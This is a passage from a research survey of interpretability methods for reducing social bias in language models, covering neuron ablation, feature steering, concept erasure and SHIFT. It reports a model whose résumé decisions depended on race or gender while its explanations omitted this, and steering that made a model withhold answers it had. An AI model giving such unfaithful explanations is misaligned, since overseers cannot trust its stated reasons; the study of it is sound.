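Martra and colleagues switched off between 1 and 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and up to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B. Religion started with one of the higher bias scores on BBQ. The table shows how that score changed when they switched off the neurons with the highest BiasScore for religion. Positive values mean the model favours stereotyped answers.

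| Model | Neurons off | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, switching off five neurons reduced one score and raised the other, while switching off 40 raised both. In the larger model, switching off 20 neurons reduced the ambiguous score by 4.5 points and reversed the other. The invented example would lead one to expect this kind of pattern.

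Across all BBQ categories, the smaller model started with an ambiguous score of only 1.70%, so there was little bias to remove. Switching off neurons linked to age changed the score to 1.89% with five neurons, 1.48% with ten and 1.35% with twenty. For race, it was 1.97% with five and 1.59% with twenty. None of the eight ablations lowered both the ambiguous and the disambiguated score, and six moved them in opposite directions. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons regulate how the model expresses bias rather than store stereotypes. But if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, there would still be about a 14% chance of the two moving in opposite directions in at least six of eight ablations.

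The changes for religion also rest on few answers, because BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion. In the smaller model, switching off five neurons reduced the surplus of stereotyped answers over opposite ones from 32 to 22, which could happen if five answers changed from stereotyped to opposite. Martra and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. The result of switching off 20 neurons in the larger model is harder to dismiss, because the surplus fell from 36 to 9.

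They also collected examples of the smaller model's output. In one prompt, a police officer approaches a Black man at night. The original model had the officer threaten to shoot him, but with the top five neurons for race switched off, the officer wanted to search him instead. Switching off the same neurons made the response to a prompt about a Latino family worse. The original model added a muddled remark about whether the family was Mexican, while the altered model wrote that the neighbours began to hate the family on finding out that they weren't white. In a third example, the original model wrote that plane passengers took a Sikh man for a terrorist. With five neurons for religion switched off, it wrote that they had him removed from the flight. Martra and colleagues picked these examples to show the range of effects, so the examples aren't evidence of how often each effect occurs.

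Switching off neurons chosen for one category sometimes also changed the bias score for another. Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish text, started with a religion score of −9.72% on ambiguous questions in a Spanish version of BBQ. The negative score means the model already leaned against the stereotype. Switching off five neurons chosen for age moved the religion score to −14.81%, and switching off twenty moved it to −7.87%.

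### Entangled or separable

Martra and colleagues conclude that models handle group membership and general abilities in separable circuits. Their main evidence is that the smaller Llama kept an average of 99.49% of its performance across four ablations and five tests of general knowledge, reasoning and prediction of ordinary text. Individual results ranged from 97.93% to 101.34%.

The tests barely cover knowledge that is closely related to the biases. Few questions about science or everyday situations depend on knowing that a sister is female or that Sikhs and Muslims have different religions. Veloso and Schütze tested the ability most likely to share neurons with a gender stereotype, and it got worse. Both results can be true, because a neuron that handles female words may be irrelevant to a physics question. An engineer who wants to know what an ablation damages should therefore test the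 facts closest to the stereotype. For religion, these might include which holidays each group celebrates.

The two studies also differ in how much bias they removed. Ablating the 50 neurons in GKnow lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer by about 20 points, while most of the changes in *Fairness Pruning* were below two points. An intervention that hardly affects bias will probably hardly affect anything else. Martra and colleagues didn't test general ability after the most dramatic ablation, of 20 religion neurons in the larger Llama, or after the 40-neuron ablation in the smaller one. The 99.49% comes from ablations of 5 or 20 neurons out of 131,072, and a model might well keep that much of its performance after losing any 20 neurons.

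Retention percentages are also misleadingly high when a model starts out weak. The smaller Llama scored 32.0% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, so random guessing, which scores about 25%, would count as retaining 78% of its performance.

Martra and colleagues also claim that each demographic category has its own circuit. They compared the top 1% of neurons for each pair of categories and divided the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one. In the Llama models the result was between 0.20 and 0.32, which they interpret as meaning that at least two thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it. That interpretation is wrong, because two lists of equal length share a third of their neurons when this ratio is 0.20 and almost half when it is 0.32. This overlap makes it less surprising that neurons chosen for age could affect answers about religion.

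### Removing neurons from a model in conversation

All these tests use isolated prompts, but people mostly use language models in conversations, where early remarks influence later answers. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that bias built up over the turns of a dialogue. They also compared permanently removing neurons with temporarily suppressing them. They tested instruction-following versions of Mistral and DeepSeek, each with about seven billion parameters, and mostly used other language models to judge the answers.

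Permanently zeroing the neurons that integrated gradients linked to bias produced the largest immediate fall in bias. But it also made the model's answers shorter, vaguer and often off-topic, even when the user's message had nothing to do with any demographic group. Nadeem and colleagues conclude that the same neurons also support ordinary factual and semantic processing, which is another example of entanglement.

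Their alternative leaves the neurons in place and multiplies their activity by a number between 0 and 1 that the system recalculates at each turn:

$$g = \sigma(\alpha S + \beta C)$$

$S$ is the amount of bias detected in the current turn, $C$ estimates how strongly biased ideas from earlier turns persist in the model, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is meant to suppress the neurons when bias appears and restore them when it goes away. With the published settings, $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.8$, it does the reverse, because more bias makes $g$ larger and leaves the neurons more active. The printed version may be missing a minus sign.

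| Quality of answers | Permanent removal | Temporary suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness to facts | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Temporary suppression scored far better in the comparison, but the unmodified model wasn't included, so the scores don't show how much either method reduced quality. Nadeem and colleagues also tested an earlier pruning method on BBQ. In DeepSeek it lowered the bias score for race from 39.2 to 31.9 and for disability from 33.8 to 24.8, but raised it for religion from 33.7 to 44.5. An average over all groups would not have shown this increase. Temporary suppression lowered the bias scores for all six groups in both models.

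### Neurons for equal and for different treatment

So far, fairness has meant giving the same answer whatever group a person belongs to, but sometimes the right answer depends on the group. For example, the United States has historically drafted men and not women, and a model that denied this for the sake of equality would be wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind each kind of judgment.

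Their ablation test uses questions about whether to raise a group's representation in a job. Black Americans are heavily underrepresented among US college teachers, so the benchmark's correct answer is to support them. Among sewing machine operators there is no such shortfall, so the correct answer is to do nothing for either group. (Whether underrepresentation justifies such support is a political question on which people disagree, but the benchmark treats it as settled.)

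For each question $c$, the team ran the model twice, once with a label giving the correct principle, $y^*$, and once with the opposite label, $y'$. They then compared each neuron's activity:

$$\Delta a_n = a_n(c, y^*) - a_n(c, y')$$

Unlike BiasScore, this keeps the sign. If different treatment is correct, the neurons with the largest positive values go into the different-treatment set and those with the most negative values go into the equal-treatment set. If equal treatment is correct, the assignment is reversed.

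In seven open models, switching off the 100 neurons per layer most linked to treating groups differently lowered accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on questions where the group matters. Switching off those most linked to treating groups equally lowered it by 20.4 points on questions where the group doesn't matter. Switching off matched random sets of neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively, so the chosen neurons clearly matter for these answers.

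The evidence that the two principles depend on different neurons is weaker. For any one question, the two sets can't overlap, because one contains the highest values and the other the lowest. Zhang and colleagues measured how each set affects the kind of question it was chosen for. To show that the sets are separate, they would also have to switch off the equal-treatment neurons and check that the model can still tell when a difference matters. The model also reads the label "liberty" or "difference" just before it answers, so some of the chosen neurons may only help it read that label. Switching them off would then be like hiding the instruction.

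Still, the distinction exposes a risk in methods such as *Fairness Pruning*. A neuron gets a high BiasScore if it reacts to the difference between "man" and "woman", whether or not that difference is relevant to the answer. Switching it off could make a model less likely to describe a nurse as female by default, but also less accurate about who had to register for the draft. BBQ wouldn't detect the second change, because none of its questions depend on real legal or factual differences between groups.

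## Turning a language model's interpretable features up or down

Features should be easier than neurons to adjust without changing anything else, since each one tends to respond to a single recognisable concept, such as gender bias. Experiments since 2024 have changed bias scores by turning features up or down, but a feature's name has been a poor guide to which scores change, or in which direction.

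### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced. The researchers picked 29 of the model's millions of features, and most of the 29 related to social bias or politics. They steered with one feature at a time, at strengths, called steering factors, from −20 to 20.

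To find out how strongly they could steer the model without degrading its performance, the researchers tested its general knowledge with MMLU and its medical knowledge with PubMedQA. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. They therefore measured bias only within it, using BBQ and a set of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

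| Feature | Steering factor | Change in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | Age bias down 17%, disability bias down 7% |
| Opposition to abortion | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers up 50%, anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% |
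| Left-wing ideologies | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers down 47%, anti-immigration answers down 25% |

The changes in political answers are percentage points, and the changes in bias probably are too.

Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's gender bias score on BBQ, and raised its age bias score even more. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias but not necessarily in texts about age, so the increase in age bias is an off-target effect. Likewise, adjusting the feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as adjusting the feature for immigrants taking jobs did.

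Turning up the "multiple perspectives" or "neutrality and impartiality" feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, while "multiple perspectives" left it about the same.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) show in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* how steering the "gender bias awareness" feature affected Claude's writing. They asked it to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, five with female pronouns and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse. Steering the feature seems to have made gender more prominent, which could explain why the model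 gave more stereotyped answers.

The study covered only 29 features and used only multiple-choice tests. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so the scores fluctuated even without steering. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question as well as how it answered.

Written instructions can also have off-target effects. Durmus and colleagues told Claude to hold various views on abortion. Depending on the instruction, it chose anti-abortion answers 13% to 83% of the time and anti-immigration answers 16% to 51% of the time. Opinions on the two subjects tend to go together in American politics, so the model may have been realistically portraying someone with those views. That explanation is less convincing for the link between awareness of gender bias and prejudice about age.

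### Why a feature's name doesn't predict its effect

The autoencoder's encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and so what people call it. Steering uses only the feature's direction in the decoder, $d$. If $u$ is the output vector of a possible next word, steering at strength $\alpha$ changes that word's score by

$$\alpha\, u \cdot d + \text{the effect through later layers}$$

leaving out rescaling. The autoencoder's training doesn't check what happens to the model's output when someone adds $d$ to a text where the feature would normally be inactive.

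A feature's name also gives its topic but not its stance. A feature named "gender bias", for example, may respond both to sexist jokes and to complaints about them, so an engineer can't tell from the name whether turning it up will produce more jokes or more complaints.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often features that respond to certain words also make the model produce those words. They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each feature, they listed the 20 words that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much likelier the listed words become when the feature is turned up on a neutral prompt. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores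 in the late ones.

One early feature responds to the word "primary". When the researchers turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A late feature promotes the word "hair", although "hair" isn't among the words that activate it most. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Keeping only features with high output scores raised the larger Gemma model's average steering score at layer 20 from 0.29 to 0.55 on a test with 500 concepts. Some of this gain probably comes from dropping the concepts that had no effective feature. Asking the model to mention the concept scored higher, at 1.08.

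### Choosing features by correlation or by attribution

Engineers can choose which features to ablate by looking for those whose activity correlates with a demographic group, or by using attribution to find those that affect the model's answer. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared the two approaches in Gemma-2-9B.

They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and told it to attach a label to each, such as a race or a gender. Labelling names tests knowledge that a model may legitimately need. Labelling professions reveals stereotypes, because nobody can tell a janitor's race from the job. For each task, they ranked the features in every layer by correlation and by attribution, then set the top 100 in each layer to zero. They measured bias as the distance between the model's distribution of labels $P$ and a reference distribution $R$:

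$$KL(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race and gender, $R$ gives every group an equal share, so the distance is zero if the model assigns each race to janitors equally often. A third task covers the education level of people in each profession, and its $R$ comes from official US statistics.

| Task used to choose features | Chosen by | Accuracy on names | Distance for professions |
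|---|---|---|---|
| Race: none ablated | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of names | Both | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Gender: none ablated | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Education: none ablated | | | 1.692 |
| Education of professions | Attribution | | 2.969 |
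| Education of professions | Correlation | | 1.172 |

For race, ablating the features chosen by attribution reduced bias by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Ablating the features that correlated with race increased bias by 24%. Ablating only the features that met both criteria nearly doubled bias.

For education, the results were reversed. Ablating the features chosen by attribution made the model default to "Bachelor" for most professions, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. For teachers, it had answered "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25% of the time, but afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". Ablating the features chosen by correlation brought the answers closer to the official statistics on average, but not for every profession. American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate, and the model had always answered that lawyers have a doctorate, but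 after this ablation it did so only 43% of the time.

The averages also hid differences between professions in the race results. Ablating the features chosen by attribution made the model's labels much more even for engineers but more skewed for janitors and carpenters.

Shan and Mueller's further tests cast doubt on their conclusion that stereotypes and the recognition of demographic groups depend on separate mechanisms, so that engineers can remove one without the other. A mechanism for stereotypes shouldn't depend on where the model writes the label. But when Shan and Mueller told the model to write the label before each word instead of after it, every ablation for race increased racial bias and made the model worse at recognising names.

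According to their descriptions, the ablated features with the highest attribution scores respond to dates, technical language and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller think the model uses formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. But the prompts demanded a strictly formatted list, so these features may instead have helped the model produce the format. That would explain why the results changed with the format, and why ablating features chosen by attribution raised the perplexity of the output by an average of 30%, compared with 4% for features chosen by correlation.

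The team also tested the model on Winogender, a set of sentences in which it must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On 240 sentences that go against occupational stereotypes, ablating features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Ablating features chosen in other ways raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, a difference of about two or three sentences. The team didn't ablate a random set of features for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the choice of features mattered.

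A ranking can also miss useful features. An autoencoder sometimes splits one concept among several features, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the most effective approach.

### Features across languages and social categories

If a feature represented stereotyping in general, ablating it should have a similar effect across groups and languages. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested this in three models with eight to nine billion parameters.

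They chose features using a multilingual version of BBQ. In one story, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The team gave the model the story once with the answer "grandfather" and once with "grandson", and looked for the features whose activity differed most. Both versions mention the grandfather, so this is a sensible way to avoid features that merely respond to the mention of old people. They then ablated each feature separately and measured bias in English, Spanish and Dutch on SHADES, a different set of stereotypes.

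Of the 139 features that had descriptions, 123 had one that matched the social category the team had used to find them. The effects of ablation were much less consistent. It reduced bias in 62.5% of cases with one collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 43.4% with another collection for the same model. For disability, ablation increased bias by an average of 0.280 with the first Llama collection and reduced it by an average of 0.090 with a collection for Gemma.

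Chance may account for many of these changes. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction even if ablation did nothing. The observed shares were 9.6% for the first Llama collection, 4.3% for Qwen, 3.1% for Gemma and 1.8% for the second Llama collection. The team also replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, so if they compared the result with the untouched model, some of each change comes from reconstruction error. Every ablation would share that error, which could explain why even the average effect on disability bias was so large.

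Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured how consistent an effect was across languages or categories by dividing its standard deviation by its average absolute size, and counted it as stable if the ratio was below 0.5. Suppose ablating a feature lowers bias by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 in three languages. The ratio is about 0.16, so the effect is stable. If the changes are instead −0.20, +0.05 and −0.05, the ratio is about 1.0, so the effect is not stable.

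By this standard, between 6% and 18% of features in each collection had stable effects across languages, but none of the 2,480 features had a stable effect across social categories. This is partly expected because the team chose each feature for one category, and random noise also raises the ratio when effects are small. But a feature would also get a high ratio if ablating it reduced bias about age and increased bias about disability, so an unstable effect isn't necessarily confined to one category. Engineers would therefore need to test each ablation on every category and in every language the model's users speak.

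### Side effects of steering against bias

Most steering experiments take their direction from contrasting sets of texts and not from an autoencoder. The off-target effects are similar.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compares steering in models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into something like an assistant. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the original models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate measures hid this difference. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates the model's activity in fewer directions, so a push in one direction affects more things. The public mostly uses fine-tuned models, so testing steering only on the original ones could be misleading.

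Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models and measured a wide range of other behaviour, including truthfulness, flattery and political opinions. They summarised the off-target changes as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the model's score on test $d$, and the $n$ tests exclude the behaviour that they were trying to change. Squaring the differences means that improvements count the same as damage, so the total shows how much else changed but not whether the model got worse.

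Steering against bias brought small gains, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests. It also unpredictably changed how often two of the models made things up. In one setting, reducing a Qwen model's bias on BBQ seemed to make it more willing to agree with openly toxic statements about demographic groups. Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt looked relevant. This reduced side effects for other behaviours but worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias resemble ordinary questions.

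Reducing one bias can also increase another, much as ablating heads in CLIP helped female doctors at the expense of nurses. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for this in ten language models. They targeted bias about gender, race, religion or profession and then measured all four with StereoSet. Two of their four techniques use interpretability directly. Both find a direction $v$ of length 1 that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is" in the model's activity, and remove it:

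$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

One applies the projection in a single layer and the other in the last five. (Researchers have used similar projections on models that make hiring decisions.) The third technique, BiasEdit, trains small networks to rewrite some of the model's weights, using earlier experiments on where bias arises to help choose which layers to edit. The fourth just adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

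The iCAT score, which combines lack of bias with coherence, improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of 160 experiments and worsened significantly for other biases in 31.5% of 480 measurements. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only improvements and the second only declines. Both combine results from all four techniques. The religion results are especially noisy because they rest on 78 test items.

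Removing the direction from one layer lowered the targeted stereotype score in 14 of 40 runs, and removing it from five layers did so in 17. The written instruction lowered the score in 18 runs and BiasEdit in 29, although BiasEdit had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples. The two techniques that rely most on interpretability therefore failed more often than they worked, and did no better than the written instruction.

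A broader comparison also favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, including two that steer with autoencoder features. They tried to make the models express 500 concepts and measured side effects on language quality, ability and safety, including both BBQ scores. No method that steers the model's activity made the models express the concepts more strongly than a written prompt did without causing more side effects overall. Most of the concepts were unrelated to bias, so the result concerns steering in general.

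### When answering less looks like fairness

Some of the apparent successes may also come from the way BBQ scores ambiguous questions. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions like the one about the grandfather's phone, and 100 disambiguated ones where the story makes clear who struggled. Engineers then steer the model, and the only effect is that it answers "unknown" more often.

| | Before | After |
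|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions where it names a person | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Of those answers, number that follow the stereotype | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Ambiguous bias score | 40% | 10% |
| Disambiguated questions where it names a person | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Of those answers, number that follow the stereotype | 55 (55%) | 33 (55%) |
| Disambiguated bias score | 10% | 10% |
| Disambiguated questions answered correctly | 85 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

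The ambiguous bias score has fallen by three quarters, although the model is just as likely as before to follow the stereotype when it names someone. It makes fewer stereotyped guesses overall, which is a benefit, but it now also answers "unknown" to 40 questions whose answers are in the text.

This happens because the formula for the ambiguous score multiplies by the error rate. On these questions the error rate is $r$, the share where the model names a person, so a lower $r$ brings the score closer to zero even if the model's preference for stereotyped answers stays the same. The disambiguated score is not multiplied by the error rate.

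Li, Song and colleagues separated the two factors in October 2026, in *Beyond Bias Scores* (a different paper from the 2025 one with the same main title). They calculated the average difference in Qwen2.5-7B's activity between stereotyped and other answers, then removed this direction from the model. The bias score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 BBQ categories, but the score for disambiguated questions fell in only eight. The model also named a person less often in every category.

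| Category | Ambiguous questions where it names a person | Ambiguous bias score | Disambiguated bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 89.2% → 54.2% | 37.3% → 2.0% | 6.5% → 1.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 90.7% → 90.0% | 7.6% → 1.7% | −2.3% → −5.1% |
| Age | 97.9% → 65.2% | 34.4% → 10.1% | 0.7% → 2.7% |
| Religion | 84.5% → 48.5% | 7.5% → 7.2% | 1.7% → 7.5% |

Even "eight of 11" overstates the improvement in fairness, because a lower score isn't always fairer. For race, the disambiguated score was already below zero and fell further. The disambiguated score moved closer to zero in four of the 11 categories, moved further away in six and stayed the same in one.

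For age, about half of the fall in the ambiguous score comes from the drop in $r$, and the rest comes from a real change in preference. For religion, the ambiguous score hardly changed because the model answered less often while the share of its answers that followed the stereotype rose from about 54% to 57%.

Steering also made the model withhold answers it should have given. Across 1,500 disambiguated questions from six categories, it changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown". For religion questions, it changed 83.2%, and accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. An assistant that withheld answers like this whenever someone mentioned a religion would be of little use to religious people.

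This test was deliberately severe, and the problem is not universal. Answering less often accounted for more than half of the change in only 17% of 99 combinations of model and settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ambiguous score didn't change in any of six categories, while the disambiguated score fell in all six. Researchers can't predict this from the description of the method, so they have to measure the answer rate for each model. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that a single BBQ score can't distinguish a preference for stereotyped answers from overconfidence.

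Anthropic's two most promising features could have worked partly by making Claude choose "unknown" more often, which would be natural for a model steered towards neutrality. The published results don't include answer rates. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out this explanation, because gains on ambiguous questions can cancel losses on disambiguated ones.

Li and colleagues also tried to build a better direction by calculating how small changes in the model's activity affect the score of each possible answer. They chose the direction that most changes the balance between the stereotyped answer and its opposite while leaving the score for "unknown" roughly the same. On new questions, steering along this direction changed the share of "unknown" answers by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the original direction. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 49.3%, slightly higher than without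 steering, while the original direction had lowered it to 45.8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, where the original direction had barely affected the answer rate, the new one slightly strengthened the model's preference for stereotypes.

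## Removing gender and race from a model's internal representations

Steering a language model against bias often has off-target effects, but two studies from 2025 got better results on narrower tasks. One stopped a classifier from guessing people's professions from their gender. The other nearly closed the race and gender gaps in language models' decisions about whom to interview for a job. The two studies are probably the best evidence so far that interpretability can make a model fairer.

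### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that learned only to recognise gender would get every training label right. The team then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

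The classifier is a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B, with a linear layer on top. The language model processes the biography, and the linear layer makes a prediction from the average activity in one of the language model's later layers. Only the linear layer is trained on the biographies.

Most ways of removing a misleading cue need labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed their method, SHIFT, for cases where nobody has such examples. It has four steps:

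1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

For the first step, the effect of feature $f$ on a biography $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\text{IE}(f) = m(x \mid f = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

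where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the team estimated the effects from gradients. They kept 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

For the second step, they looked at the texts that activate each feature most and the words it makes more likely. One feature responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept one that responds to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant.

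Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows in advance what the misleading cue is. This experiment doesn't fully test that, because they judged the features themselves and had built the training data around gender. They also acknowledge that different people may label features differently.

### Accuracy for male nurses and female professors

The table shows results on the balanced test set, in percent. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier predicts "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A perfect classifier would do so 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

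| Method | Pythia: correct | Pythia: matches gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: correct | Gemma: matches gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons ablated, chosen on balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features ablated, chosen on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
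| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never uses. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

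Let $P$ be the percentage of correct answers and $G$ the percentage that match gender. With four groups of equal size, average accuracy is $P + G - 50$ for people who fit the pattern in the training data (male professors and female nurses) and $P - G + 50$ for everyone else. In Gemma, SHIFT without retraining raised accuracy from about 36% to 75% for people who don't fit the pattern, but lowered it from nearly 100% to 78% for those who do. Part of the improvement in equality therefore came from this drop. Retraining raised accuracy to about 93% for people who don't fit the pattern and 97% for those who do, only slightly less than the second group had before SHIFT.

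Retraining is also a demanding test of whether the ablation worked. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so the new linear layer could have learned to use any remaining trace of gender, but it did so only slightly.

Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Using the balanced data to choose neurons didn't work well either, and in Gemma it lowered the worst group's accuracy. They attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the neurons most involved in recognising gender also help to recognise the profession.

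The concept bottleneck predicts the profession from how similar a biography is to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". In Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT for the worst group before retraining, but slightly worse afterwards. The bottleneck requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, while SHIFT requires someone to recognise irrelevant ones.

The improvement in Gemma may be larger than usual, because the team chose the layer where the original classifier did worst on balanced data. The quality of the autoencoder also matters. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. A recent design, Matryoshka, was best at removing the unwanted cue, even though it was slightly worse at reconstructing the model's activity. They also found that simpler methods beat autoencoders on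 several of the benchmark's eight kinds of test. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the search for influential features with a sparse regression. They report similar accuracy with much less computation on a task where a classifier must handle data unlike its training data.

Telling professors from nurses is an easy case for this approach. The biographies contain plenty of information about people's work, and the two professions have distinctive vocabularies, so the classifier can tell them apart without using gender.

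### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each person. Every résumé appeared in several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

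The models showed almost no bias with short, generic prompts. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. It was 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then leading commercial models. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and some individual instructions gave gaps of up to 15 points.

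All of these gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large without the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, so that language doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before they answered removed the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned either. In one case, it described a Black woman's government experience as transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected a white man with the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government.

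### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's remedy belongs to a family of methods called concept erasure, which remove information about an attribute from a model's activity. They found the directions for race and gender with a separate dataset of invented decisions about hiring, credit and similar matters, which Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model in 2023. In each layer, they averaged the model's activity over all the texts about one group, $r_+$, and over all the texts about the other, $r_-$. The direction $u$ is the difference between the averages, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and the result scaled to length 1:

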